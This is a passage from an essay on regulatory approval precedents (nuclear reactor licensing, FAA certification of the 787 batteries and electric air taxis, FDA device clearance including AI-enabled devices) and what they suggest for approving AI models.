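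Larger reactors also posed a different kind of danger. After a reactor shuts down, radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 7% of the previous level. A reactor that generates 200 megawatts of electricity produces roughly 600 megawatts of heat, so its fuel still gives off about 42 megawatts just after shutdown. For a reactor that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity, the figure is about 210 megawatts, more than the entire electrical output of Dresden I. If the cooling fails, this heat can melt the core. Experts had been confident that a containment building would hold even then, but manufacturers hadn't enlarged the buildings in proportion to the reactors. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach containment. The safety argument behind earlier approvals therefore no longer applied to new applications, even though the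 proposed plants looked like bigger versions of approved ones.

Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, so the caseload per employee rose nearly fivefold. The average construction permit review lengthened from about one year to more than 18 months.

The AEC wanted faster decisions too. In 1965 it asked a seven-member panel to study its procedures, and most of the members worked for or advised utilities and reactor manufacturers. The panel praised the staff and wanted to cut the time needed for a permit to about six months. The AEC adopted many of the panel's proposals, but it refused to stop its hearing boards from looking into technical questions themselves in contested cases. Industry influenced the process but didn't get everything it wanted. Congress had created a more serious problem by making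 the industry's growth one of the AEC's goals, which gave the agency a reason to favor applicants even when nobody lobbied it.

### Design criteria drawn from past permits

By the mid-1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had reviewed enough plants to write general design criteria describing what an acceptable one should contain. The AEC's *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR 50* (1967) records that the commissioners had approved a version of these criteria in November 1965. The AEC published a revised draft for comment in 1967, and its *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plant Construction Permits* offered the draft as "interim guidance". The AEC issued the final criteria in 1971. Utilities had ordered 68 reactors from 1966 to 1968, so companies planned much of the American fleet around draft criteria.

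The criteria, which cover matters such as containment, backup power and emergency cooling, grew directly out of individual licenses. Okrent's later history of reactor safety explains how the AEC arrived at them, and a reviewer in The Public Interest described the book as consisting almost entirely of specific problems from the licensing of particular plants. The final text also defines its scope by precedent, applying to water-cooled plants similar to those for which the AEC had already issued construction permits.

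Officials met a problem at one plant, worked out an answer and later required the same of everyone, which is roughly what supporters of case-by-case approval hope for. But this method could produce requirements only for problems that reviewers had noticed, and it could not show whether the required equipment would work. A criterion can require an emergency cooling system that nobody has tested at full scale.

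### Emergency cooling

Once officials could no longer count on containment, public safety depended on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks. Since the early 1960s the AEC had planned to stage such an accident in a test reactor in Idaho. In 1963 it hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965, but poor management, design changes and tight budgets delayed it. The AEC also diverted some of the money to fast breeder reactors, which it considered a higher priority.

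In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests on an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the original break without reaching the core. The tests showed that experts couldn't reliably predict what would happen in equipment the AEC had been approving for years. They didn't prove that emergency cooling systems would fail in a real reactor, because the model differed from one in many ways.

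The AEC tried to settle the matter quietly. It withheld the test results even from its oversight committee in Congress, and in June 1971 it published interim criteria before its own task force had finished studying the problem. When news of the tests came out, critics called on the AEC to stop licensing plants and shut down the 11 already operating. Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the critics' doubts.

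The AEC then held a single hearing on emergency cooling for all reactors, to avoid repeating the same arguments in every licensing case. It began in early 1972, took up 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. By Kaplow's reasoning, there were now enough similar cases to justify the considerable work of making a rule. The hearing also revealed disagreements among the AEC's own experts that applicants and the public had not been able to see in individual decisions.

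According to Walker and Wellock, the final rule made small but important revisions to the interim criteria, such as lowering the maximum temperature for the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The AEC had moved from individual decisions to a rule because it had so many cases, but it did so before the most important experiment had been done. The Idaho reactor did not run its first loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel until late 1978, about five years after the rule.

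### New requirements for old plants

When a regulator learns something after approving a plant, it can apply the lesson only to future plants or demand changes to existing ones, which is called backfitting. The interim cooling criteria of 1971 were an early example, because some utilities had to run their reactors at lower temperatures and so produce less electricity. In 1975 a worker at Browns Ferry checked for air leaks with a lit candle and started a fire that burned for over seven hours. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work that year, issued a series of new fire protection rules in response.

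Since the 1980s the NRC has usually had to show that a backfit would substantially improve safety and that the improvement justifies the cost. It doesn't have to show this if the change is necessary for "adequate protection", a broad phrase from the 1954 act. So the more changes the NRC considers necessary for adequate protection, the fewer it has to justify on cost.

Backfits are expensive partly because they cause delay. If a utility has borrowed $300 million at 8% interest for a half-built plant, a year's delay costs $24 million in interest, on top of the cost of the changes themselves. Utilities learned this during the dispute over the warm water that power plants discharged into rivers and lakes. They first resisted installing cooling towers, but then found that lawsuits, postponements and a worse public reputation were worse than paying for the towers.

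Industry and regulators disagreed about how much of the delay and cost was the regulator's fault. One utility executive called licensing "a modern day Spanish Inquisition" run by people with no economic discipline. Peter Morris, who headed the AEC's reactor licensing division, replied that his staff could decide an uncontested case within seven months if the application was perfect, but that they never received a perfect application.

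There is evidence that manufacturers would have had cost problems even without regulation. In the three years after the Oyster Creek order, General Electric and Westinghouse sold 12 complete plants at fixed prices and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them, because they had estimated the costs from much smaller plants. Utilities were also disappointed when they scaled up their coal plants, which didn't need a reactor license. "We hoped the new machines would run just like the old ones," one executive said of his coal units. "They sure as hell don't." It is therefore implausible that regulation caused all of the growth in reactor costs, but we can't tell from this how much it caused, because the AEC was changing its requirements while companies were building.

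Even perfect accounts would not fully settle the disagreement. If the regulator approves a reactor with an untested cooling system, then discovers a flaw and orders a repair, the utility will count the repair as a cost of regulation. But the utility could build the plant early only because the regulator had not required testing first, so part of the repair bill is a deferred cost of quick approval. An AI developer can usually repair a model on its own computers much more cheaply than a utility can rebuild part of a power plant, but if it has published the model's weights, it can't repair the copies other people have downloaded.

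### Approving a design once

In 1989 the NRC adopted a different procedure, Part 52. A manufacturer can ask the NRC to certify a standard reactor design, which it does by issuing a rule after public comment. A utility can then apply for a single license to build and operate a reactor of that design. The NRC settles most safety questions before construction begins, and afterward mainly checks that the company has built what it promised. This largely meets the objection Douglas raised in 1961.

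Certification also lets later applicants reuse work from the first application, so each utility doesn't have to negotiate its own terms. But the manufacturer must finish much more of the design in advance, which suits a mature technology better than one that changes every few months. Certification doesn't guarantee cheap plants either. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia used a certified design and a combined license, but began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, years late and far over budget.

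The AEC based its criteria on past licenses, which were mostly for water-cooled plants. The criteria therefore assumed water cooling, and companies that use molten salt or gas have had to argue for exceptions. The first widely adopted design thus shaped the standard for its later competitors without anyone planning it. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a framework for reactors of any type, and the NRC proposed one, Part 53, in October 2024. It relies more on safety goals and risk estimates than on requirements for particular equipment.

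In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, with final rules due by November 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. In June 2025 he dismissed one of its commissioners, the first such dismissal in the agency's history. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a 2026 Energy Innovation Reform Project report by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, describes the aims of the overhaul as greater speed, efficiency and consistency. It finds that the reforms are making the NRC more efficient, but warns that further changes need careful targeting to avoid undermining public confidence. The AEC damaged that confidence in 1971, when it rushed out its cooling criteria to keep licensing on schedule.

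## Approving new aircraft technology, from Boeing 787 batteries to electric air taxis

The Atomic Energy Commission started with a broad legal test and few detailed rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, has had detailed rules for decades, but manufacturers keep building features that the rules don't cover. The FAA then writes requirements, called special conditions, for the new feature on that one aircraft design.

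A manufacturer needs a type certificate confirming that each new design meets the FAA's safety standards. If the agency's rules lack adequate standards for a "novel or unusual" feature, it adds special conditions, which must make the aircraft as safe as the existing rules would. FAA engineers draft these conditions with the applicant's full participation. The agency usually publishes a proposal for comment, but sometimes it takes comments only after issuing final conditions. The FAA's *Rosemount Aerospace Inc. Modification to Airbus Model A330-200 and A330-300 Airplanes* (2009) both issued final conditions for lithium batteries and requested comments on them.

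Special conditions apply to one model and to later models on the same certificate that share the feature, but they also show other manufacturers what to expect. According to the FAA's *Boeing Model 787 Series Airplanes*, when the agency set conditions for a new kind of seat on the Boeing 737 in 2007, it announced that it would require special conditions for all applications with such seats. The labor board in *Wyman-Gordon* had also announced a general requirement while deciding one case. The FAA avoids most of the legal difficulty by issuing separate conditions for each later aircraft, so every manufacturer gets its own order.

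### Nine conditions for the 787's batteries

Boeing applied for a type certificate for its 787 airliner in March 2003. In September 2004 it told the FAA that it wanted to use two large lithium-ion batteries of the same model. One was the main battery, and the other started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail.

The FAA had written its battery rules for older technologies. It had added rules in 1977 and 1978 after nickel-cadmium batteries caused fires as they became more common in small airplanes. Lithium-ion batteries are more prone to thermal runaway, in which heat and pressure inside a cell keep building by themselves, and some contain a flammable liquid.

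In April 2007 the FAA proposed nine conditions, similar to those it had adopted for the Airbus A380 a few months earlier. The FAA's *Boeing Model 787-8 Airplane; Lithium Ion Battery Installation* (2007) contains the final text, which took effect on November 13. The second condition requires that the design "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". The others cover safe cell temperatures, toxic gases, flammable and corrosive fluids, heat from short circuits, charging, low-charge warnings and maintenance.

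Only the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, commented. It asked the FAA to make sure that battery gases could not enter the cabin and that the crew could put out a battery fire. The FAA replied that the conditions already limited gases to less than hazardous quantities and were intended to prevent fires, and it left them unchanged.

### What Boeing assumed

The conditions set out what the battery had to achieve, and Boeing proposed how to prove it. Boeing hired the French company Thales to design the system that included the batteries, and Thales hired the Japanese company GS Yuasa to make them. Thales and GS Yuasa did the analyses and tests. Boeing reviewed this work and compiled the safety assessment, dated September 2009. Some of the reviewers were Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorized to act on its behalf, though only the FAA itself could issue the type certificate.

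The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, later reconstructed the 787 battery's approval in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). Boeing's targets were for a battery to release smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours and spill flammable fluid less than once in a billion. But Boeing believed that only overcharging could start a fire. It assumed that a cell that short-circuited internally might release smoke, but that the heat would not spread to neighboring cells.

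This assumption rested largely on one test. In November 2006 GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through a cell in a prototype battery to cause a short circuit. The cell heated up and smoked, and the adjacent cells got warmer but did not release any gas. GS Yuasa ran the test at the mild temperature of a typical flight and did not ground the battery case, meaning that it did not connect the case electrically as on the airplane. After the failures of 2013, investigators ran similar tests under other conditions:

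| Nail test | Case grounded? | Temperature | Did runaway spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | About 50–59°F | No |
| NTSB and the testing company UL | No | 158°F | Yes, to all cells |
| Japan's safety board, first test | Yes | 158°F | Yes |
| Japan's safety board, second test | Yes | 86°F | Yes |
| Japan's safety board, third test | No | 86°F | No |

Thermal runaway stayed within one cell only when the battery was both ungrounded and fairly cool, which is how GS Yuasa had tested it. Five tests are too few to estimate how often runaway would spread in service, but one more test, on a grounded battery, might have exposed the mistake.

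Boeing's prediction that a cell would release gas about once in 10 million flight hours also came from GS Yuasa. The company had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, and none had failed. The NTSB accepted the statistical method as normal industry practice, but found no documented comparison of the strain on cells in factories and in airplanes. For example, changes in an airplane's altitude stress its cells in ways that industrial batteries never experience.

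Boeing also set the new battery's maximum operating temperature at 158°F, the same as for the nickel-cadmium batteries in other airplanes. In the NTSB's tests, the lithium-ion cells began to heat themselves at 144°F. French investigators objected that the equipment couldn't measure such slow heating reliably. Even if they are right, a limit taken from a battery with different chemistry was a poor guide to what the new one could withstand.

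### Two failures in 52,000 hours

The FAA certified the 787 in August 2011. On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. The airplane had flown for only 169 hours. The passengers and crew had already left, but one firefighter suffered minor injuries. Nine days later, the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 flying in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing.

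All 787s together had flown fewer than 52,000 hours. At the predicted rate, the expected number of such failures was 52,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or about 0.005, and the chance of two or more was well below 1 in 10,000. The prediction was almost certainly wrong, so the FAA had good reason to act before anyone knew why the batteries had failed.

On January 16 the FAA ordered US operators to stop flying the 787 until they had modified the battery system or taken other action the agency approved. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013) cites the release of flammable liquid, heat damage and smoke on two airplanes. Only one US airline was flying 787s, and it had six. Other countries grounded their 787s too.

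Boeing added insulation between the cells and put each battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct that carries gases out of the airplane. The FAA required these changes in April, and the 787 returned to service. Airlines lost about three months of flights because of the mistake, but no one died, partly because the fleet was small and regulators could ground all of it at once.

No one, including the NTSB, established what had caused the short circuit in Boston. But the board concluded that Boeing had failed to design for its worst effects, and that the FAA had failed to notice. The second condition already prohibited thermal runaway, but nobody had clearly linked it to Boeing's assumption or to a test that would check it. The available minutes of the monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA contain no discussion of the assumption. In March 2014, a joint FAA and Boeing team found the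 787 "soundly designed" and said that both organizations had effective ways to identify and correct problems, although their process had missed this one until two batteries had failed.

### Why public comment missed the mistake

Boeing didn't finish its safety assessment until 2009, so commenters in 2007 couldn't have criticized it. GS Yuasa had already done its nail test, but the FAA didn't mention it in its notice. The FAA also didn't mention a fire in November 2006, when a prototype 787 battery went into thermal runaway while the supplier Securaplane was charging it. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit followed by overcharging. Outside experts who knew about that fire could have asked what would happen if a cell short-circuited in flight.

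The FAA had also told Boeing in January 2007, almost four months before publishing the proposed conditions, that it could go ahead with its planned tests and analyses. The public could therefore comment on what the battery had to achieve, but not on how Boeing would prove it.

The pilots came closest to the eventual solution. They wanted the design to keep gases out of the cabin, and the duct that the FAA required in 2013 does that. They asked for protection in case prevention failed, though they didn't identify Boeing's mistake. An agency with little experience of a technology should take such requests seriously because they don't depend on predicting the cause of an accident.

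A second notice about the 787, on flying without normal electrical power, drew no comments, according to the FAA's *Boeing Model 787-8 Airplane; Operation without Normal Electrical Power*. Few outsiders have the time and expertise to study such notices, so a lack of comments is weak evidence that a condition is adequate.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA set up panels of independent experts to advise on how to certify new technology, starting as early as possible in each program. Panel members could examine confidential test results that public commenters can't see. In August 2014 the FAA was still holding internal meetings about how to carry out the recommendation.

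### Tougher terms for later batteries

The NTSB also wanted every new design with a built-in rechargeable lithium-ion battery to pass a test in which one cell goes into thermal runaway. The FAA answered that it was working with industry on a revised standard that would include such a test. Until that was ready, it would tell each new applicant individually which tests and analyses it would accept. It was also checking batteries it had already approved.

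The wording of the conditions also became broader. The 2007 text required safe cell temperatures during charging and discharging, and during any failure of the charging or monitoring system that the manufacturer had not shown to be "extremely remote". The FAA's *Special conditions* (2022) requires safe temperatures "under all foreseeable operating conditions". The 2007 ban on hazardous gases made the same exception for very unlikely failures, but the 2022 text covers gases from any battery failure. A manufacturer can no longer avoid these requirements just by calculating that a failure is extremely unlikely, which is the kind of calculation that went wrong on the 787.

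By 2017 the FAA was also applying special conditions to non-rechargeable lithium batteries, as in *The Boeing Company, Model 787-9 Series Airplanes; Non-Rechargeable Lithium Battery Installations* (2017). Ten years after the first 787 conditions, the agency was still attaching battery requirements to individual aircraft models. This let it tighten the terms for new applicants quickly, but manufacturers had to follow a series of separate notices to know its current requirements.

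### Air taxis and the change of route in 2022

Electric air taxis are a harder case because almost the whole aircraft is new. Joby Aviation's model carries a pilot and four passengers, and its six electric engines tilt so that it can take off like a helicopter and cruise like an airplane. The FAA, which calls this type of aircraft "powered-lift", had no safety standards for it.

At first the FAA planned to certify winged air taxis as small airplanes with special conditions. In April 2022 it abruptly decided to treat them as a "special class", the aviation news site The Air Current reported. For a special class, the FAA selects suitable requirements from its rules for airplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers, and writes new ones where none fit. The resulting "airworthiness criteria" apply to one aircraft model.

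Joby had applied in November 2018, almost three and a half years before the FAA changed course. The FAA extended the application's three-year limit and updated the applicable rules to those of June 2022. Being first did not protect Joby from the change, but later developers could start on the right route.

The FAA published the proposed criteria for Joby on November 8, 2022, and allowed 30 days for comments. Plane & Pilot's *FAA Clarifies Joby Path to Certification* considered that too short for such a complicated mixture of rules. The agency later extended the deadline to December 22.

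### What rivals and foreign regulators objected to

Only one commenter responded to the battery conditions, but 46 responded to Joby's proposed criteria, including competitors such as Archer, Beta, Lilium and Volocopter, and the aviation regulators of Europe, Britain, Canada, Japan, China and Brazil. Rivals had a strong reason to read the proposal closely because they could expect the FAA to set similar requirements for them. In *Special Class Airworthiness Criteria for the Joby Aero, Inc. Model JAS4-1 Powered-Lift* (2024), the FAA answers the objections at length and explains what it changed.

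One of the most useful objections was to the phrase "loss of thrust", which the FAA had taken from older rules that assume an engine simply stops. On Joby's aircraft, a fault in the controls could also make an engine push too hard or leave it pointing in the wrong direction. The agency replaced the phrase with "critical change of thrust", which covers all of these failures. Much like the temperature limit for the 787's battery, the original phrase had worked well for earlier aircraft but relied on an assumption that was wrong for the new one. This time, outsiders pointed out the problem before the approval.

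The table gives some of the other objections.

| Subject | What commenters said | What the FAA did |
|---|---|---|
| Device to scare off birds | Remove the requirement | Removed it for lack of data, but kept the bird-strike tests |
| Manual backup for engine controls | A pilot probably can't control several engines by hand | Stopped assuming that a pilot could |
| Baggage fires | The proposal did too little to stop them spreading | Required fire-resistant materials, a detector, or a place where the pilot can see and reach the fire |
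| Landing in wind | Set a minimum level of safety | Required control in winds of 17 knots from any direction |
| Single failures with catastrophic results | Prohibit them, as Europe does | Added a ban for the aircraft's structure but refused one for its systems |

The biggest disagreement was about how safe an air taxi should be. Airbus, ALPA, the European, British and Canadian regulators and others wanted a higher target. The FAA responded by setting two levels. At the "essential" level, the aircraft must be able to land safely after a serious failure, though not necessarily at a planned landing site. At the "increased" level, it must be able to continue to its destination or an alternate site. The increased level is optional for Joby, which only has to meet the essential one.

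Some of these commenters may have had commercial motives, since a stricter standard would have been harder for Joby to meet. This is less of a problem than in a private negotiation, because the agency has to respond to their arguments in public, where others can judge its responses.

The FAA often refused to write criteria for the whole industry. When a commenter asked for more general wording on structural loads, it replied that the criteria were specific to Joby's design. It also removed requirements on aerobatics, landing on water and flight into known icing because Joby wasn't seeking approval for them. This spared Joby irrelevant work, but a rival planning to fly in icy weather would learn little from the criteria.

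As with the 787, the public had no say in how the applicant would prove that it met the requirements. The FAA had not accepted any industry standards for powered-lift, so it would settle the methods in "issue papers", which it uses to work through technical questions on a particular project. When commenters asked whether Joby could rely on operating procedures to satisfy the emergency-landing requirement, the FAA answered that accepting a specific method was beyond the scope of the criteria. Forty-six commenters had improved the requirements considerably, but a mistake like the one about the nail test could still go unnoticed.

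### From Joby to Archer to a general text

The FAA proposed criteria for Archer's Midnight in *Special Class Airworthiness Criteria for the Archer Aviation Inc. Model M001* (2022) on December 20, 2022, six weeks after it proposed Joby's. Both proposals drew on the same parts of the rules for small airplanes, engines and propellers, as FLYING's *FAA Issues Archer eVTOL Airworthiness Criteria for Public Comment* shows for Archer. The agency published Joby's final criteria on March 8, 2024, and Archer's on May 24, in *Special Class Airworthiness Criteria for the Archer Aviation, Inc. Model M001 Powered-Lift* (2024). The Air Current described the two final texts as "nearly identical".

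Archer therefore received almost the same terms as its rival, but it could comment on them before they became final. Joby hadn't dictated the terms. The FAA had drafted both proposals before comments on Joby's were due, so much of the similarity probably came from the agency's own template. As a follow-on applicant, Archer was in a considerably better position than Pell, who would learn of Dunmore's terms only after the regulator had settled them.

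The FAA took 16 months to finalize its proposed criteria for Joby and 17 months for Archer. The two texts are nearly identical, which by Kaplow's reasoning is a sign that a general one would save work. The agency issued general guidance in July 2025, in an advisory circular on certifying powered-lift aircraft. Advisory circulars aren't binding. They describe one acceptable way to meet a requirement, and a developer can propose another. That suits a young technology, because a company with an unusual design doesn't have to use the solutions that worked for Joby and Archer, though it will probably need more time to persuade the FAA.

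Even powered-lift aircraft differ a lot from one another. In October 2024, the FAA issued separate criteria for a tiltrotor with conventional engines in its *Special Class Airworthiness Criteria for the AgustaWestland Philadelphia Corporation Model AW609 Powered-Lift* (2024). Criteria for battery-powered engines would have been of little use to the tiltrotor's manufacturer.

A company can take years to prove that its aircraft meets the FAA's final criteria. When MRO Business Today reported on Joby's final criteria, the company had completed the third of five certification stages and expected to have its aircraft certified and operating by the end of 2025. Archer had first aimed for late 2024 and then for 2025, according to AIN's *FAA Finalizes Airworthiness Criteria for Midnight eVTOL Aircraft* (2024). At the end of 2025, neither aircraft had a type certificate. The FAA had written its general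 guidance before either company had shown that a finished air taxi could meet the individual criteria. The agency could draw on what it had learned from drafting requirements and answering comments, but not on a completed certification or any experience with passengers.

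## Medical devices and drugs, where one approval sets the standard for the next

The FAA wrote nearly identical terms for Joby and Archer, one aircraft at a time. Medical device law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) do much of this work once for each type of device. When the FDA allows the first device of a new low- or moderate-risk type onto the market, its requirements for that device become a regulation for the whole type. Later manufacturers can enter the market by showing that their devices are similar enough to one already on sale.

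### Two linked routes to market

Congress gave the FDA authority over medical devices in 1976 and sorted them into three classes. Toothbrushes are in Class I (low risk), infusion pumps in Class II (moderate risk) and pacemakers in Class III (high risk). A Class III device normally needs premarket approval, which requires evidence from the manufacturer that the device is safe and effective, usually from a clinical study.

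A lighter route is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. Kim (2026) explains in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that the two devices must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe as the old one and that the differences don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA may ask for clinical data only if it needs them for the comparison.

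The first device of a new type has no predicate. Since 1997 the FDA has been able to give such a device its own category, through De Novo classification, if its risk is low or moderate. The FDA attaches "special controls" to the category, such as required tests, training or warnings. Until 2012 a company had to apply for 510(k) clearance and be refused before it could ask for a De Novo decision, according to Alshahrani's *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

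Special controls start as conditions on the first applicant and become a rule for everyone. If AI law worked this way, the vetting a regulator demanded of Dunmore would automatically apply to Pell, but Pell could read the requirement before designing its safeguards. Pell could also cite Dunmore's approval instead of arguing from scratch that such models belong on the market.

The table gives median review times for 952 AI-enabled devices that reached the US market between 1995 and 2024. The data come from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). The figure for premarket approval is rough because only four of the devices went through it.

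| Route | Devices it is for | What the manufacturer must show | Median review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to one already on the market | Substantial equivalence | 134 days |
| De Novo classification | First of a new low- or moderate-risk type | That general and special controls are enough to make it safe and effective | 264 days |
| Premarket approval | High-risk | Safety and effectiveness | 349 days |

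### An eye test that opened a category

Diabetes can damage the retina, and patients may lose their sight if nobody notices in time. IDx-DR is software that analyzes photographs of the eye and determines by itself whether the damage is more than mild. If it is, the software recommends that the doctor refer the patient to an eye specialist. If not, it recommends another test in a year, as described in BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*.

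The company tested IDx-DR on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the kind of place where doctors would use it. It gave the right answer for 87.4% of the patients who had more than mild damage and 89.5% of those who didn't, according to figures in The Hospitalist. If 200 of every 1,000 patients had such damage, the software would find about 175 of them, miss 25 and refer 84 others unnecessarily. Those 25 might wait a year for their next test, but some would never have seen an eye specialist anyway.

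RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN180001* shows that the FDA received the De Novo request on January 12, 2018, and granted it on April 11. That took 89 days, about a third of the median for AI devices on this route, so going first doesn't always mean a long wait.

The new category covers software that screens for any retinal disease, not just damage from diabetes. Its special controls require clinical data on accuracy under realistic conditions, a training program for operators and a test of whether the training works. The label must also describe the patients and clinical setting in which the manufacturer tested the device (FDA decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*). The regulation doesn't set a minimum accuracy. That was sensible after one case, because the FDA knew which questions to ask but had little basis for choosing a number that would suit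 every retinal disease.

In November 2022 the FDA cleared a competing system from AEYE Health in the same category. Innolitics reports that AEYE's software, using one photograph of each eye, was right for 93.0% of patients with more than mild damage and 91.4% of the others. The first figure is consistent with 53 correct results among 57 patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 83.3% to 97.2%, so these results don't show that AEYE's product is more accurate than IDx-DR. AEYE's follow-on application was easier than a De Novo request in some ways, but the company still had to test its own product and show that different operators got consistent results and that novices could use the system.

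The makers of IDx-DR used 510(k) for an update too. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* shows that version 2.3 gave a usable result in 95.18% of cases, compared with 96.35% for version 2.0, and the FDA accepted the two as equivalent. The difference is small and may be due to chance. But if ten successive versions each lost as much, the last would give a usable result in only about 85% of cases, even though no single comparison would have looked alarming. A regulator can prevent this drift by also comparing each new version with the original.

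### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

Small differences can add up along a chain of predicates. A new device can also combine features that nobody has tested together, as DePuy's ASR XL hip implant did.

In a total hip replacement, a surgeon fits an artificial ball to the thigh bone and an artificial cup to the pelvis. Both parts were metal in the ASR XL, which the FDA cleared in July 2008 without a clinical study. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) used FDA records to trace the implant's predicates (the earlier devices it was compared with), then the predicates of those devices, and so on through 95 devices and more than five decades. They found that the clearance rested on three features, each compared with different devices.

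| Feature of the ASR XL | Predicates | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Porous surface that bone grows into | Mostly implants that weren't metal-on-metal | Their overall design was very different |
| Metal ball moving in a metal cup | A chain going back to three implants from before 1976 | Those three had gone out of use because they failed so often |
| Very large ball, 57 to 63 mm across | Partly implants for replacing half the joint | Their ball moves against the patient's own cartilage, not metal |

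None of the predicates had all three features. One metal-on-metal hip in use at the time, the Metasul, had good clinical evidence behind it, but it had a layer of plastic inside the cup and a ball no more than 32 mm across, so its record was little guide to how the ASR XL would perform.

In September 2008, two months after the US clearance, Australia's joint registry reported a high rate of repeat surgery among patients with the ASR implant. Between nine months and a year after the operation, they needed repeat surgery 2.6 times as often as patients with conventional hips. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the five-year rate at about 13%, more than four times the average for all hip implants. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and worldwide in 2010.

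Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem. By a standard calculation, if the true five-year rates are 3% and 13%, a trial with about 110 patients in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That isn't many patients, but five years is a long time to wait for every new hip. A national registry can reveal a problem sooner because it follows far more people, and Ardaugh and colleagues saw value in an FDA-sanctioned one. But a registry can only limit the number of patients harmed, because a company can't simply take back an implant that is already in someone's body.

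The FDA eventually asked for better evidence. In May 2011 it ordered manufacturers of metal-on-metal hips to study how their products were performing in patients, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012).

These implants were in Class III, and the 1976 law let such high-risk devices use 510(k) only until the FDA either moved the device type to a lower class or required premarket approval. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a schedule for finishing this work, but in December 2012, 19 types of high-risk device could still use 510(k). The ASR XL is therefore better evidence against using equivalence for high-risk products than against the route as a whole. It also shows how long a temporary arrangement can last, since this one had been in place for 36 years. Even premarket approval wouldn't have guaranteed a good trial.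 Redberg said in a UCSF statement (2013) that the process doesn't always include randomized trials.

A device can remain a valid predicate after its manufacturer voluntarily recalls it, unless the FDA formally removes it from the market or a court finds it adulterated or misbranded. Other companies can therefore keep relying on a product that has failed. A regulator that lets applicants rely on earlier approvals needs a record of which approvals depend on which. If Dunmore's safeguards turned out to be weak, the regulator could use that record to quickly find and recheck every model it had approved by comparison with Dunmore's.

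### AI devices in categories older than AI

By June 2026 the FDA had listed 1,614 authorizations of AI-enabled devices, of which 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances. Alshahrani counts 40 De Novo decisions and 21 premarket approvals. The FDA later cleared 181 other AI devices in categories created by 22 of the 40 De Novo decisions. The remaining 1,372 clearances, about 88%, were in categories that none of the 40 had created.

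Many AI devices therefore don't face requirements like those for IDx-DR. According to Kim, the five largest categories contain almost half of all AI devices but have no special controls relevant to AI. One example is WRDensity, which uses AI to assess breast density in medical images. The FDA cleared it in 2020, and its chain of predicates goes back to at least 1991 and includes products without AI.

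Kim argues that substantial equivalence can't work for machine learning because two models with the same design and training data may still behave differently. A review Kim cites found that 70 of 86 AI systems for reading medical images did worse on external data, a few by more than 20%. This is a strong reason to test every new AI product but a weaker one to abandon 510(k), since special controls can require such tests, as they did for AEYE. Kim goes too far in describing the route as having no testing requirements, though Kim acknowledges that at least one category has thorough controls relevant to AI.

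It's hard to say how much testing most AI devices undergo. Zapotoczny and colleagues found a registered clinical trial for only 27 of the 952 devices in their sample, but they warn that companies report trials imperfectly. A regulator would have to compare two frontier models' test results before treating them as equivalent, because a similar architecture wouldn't be enough to show that they are.

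The main defense of 510(k) is that it gets useful devices to patients sooner and at lower cost. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) compares established device types for which the FDA relaxed its requirements with types for which it didn't. The deregulated types attracted more new firms and more and better innovation, especially from smaller and less experienced companies, and prices fell for the procedures that used them. A Cato Institute brief on the study, also titled *Regulating the Innovators*, adds that deregulation can improve safety, and estimates that deregulating all 2,500 current Class II types would bring benefits of up to $55 billion a year.

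That total is based on the assumption that every device type would respond like the ones the FDA chose to deregulate. This is doubtful, because the agency had reason to start with devices it understood well. The study provides good support for lighter review once a regulator has experience with a type of product, but much less evidence about how to treat the first product of that type.

### The first high-risk device waits longer

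If later applicants can build on the first application, a company may prefer to let another go first. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, measured the disadvantage of being first among high-risk medical devices. Later applicants need premarket approval too, so they don't get an easier legal route. If they are still approved faster, the reason must be the applications themselves or how the FDA reviews them.

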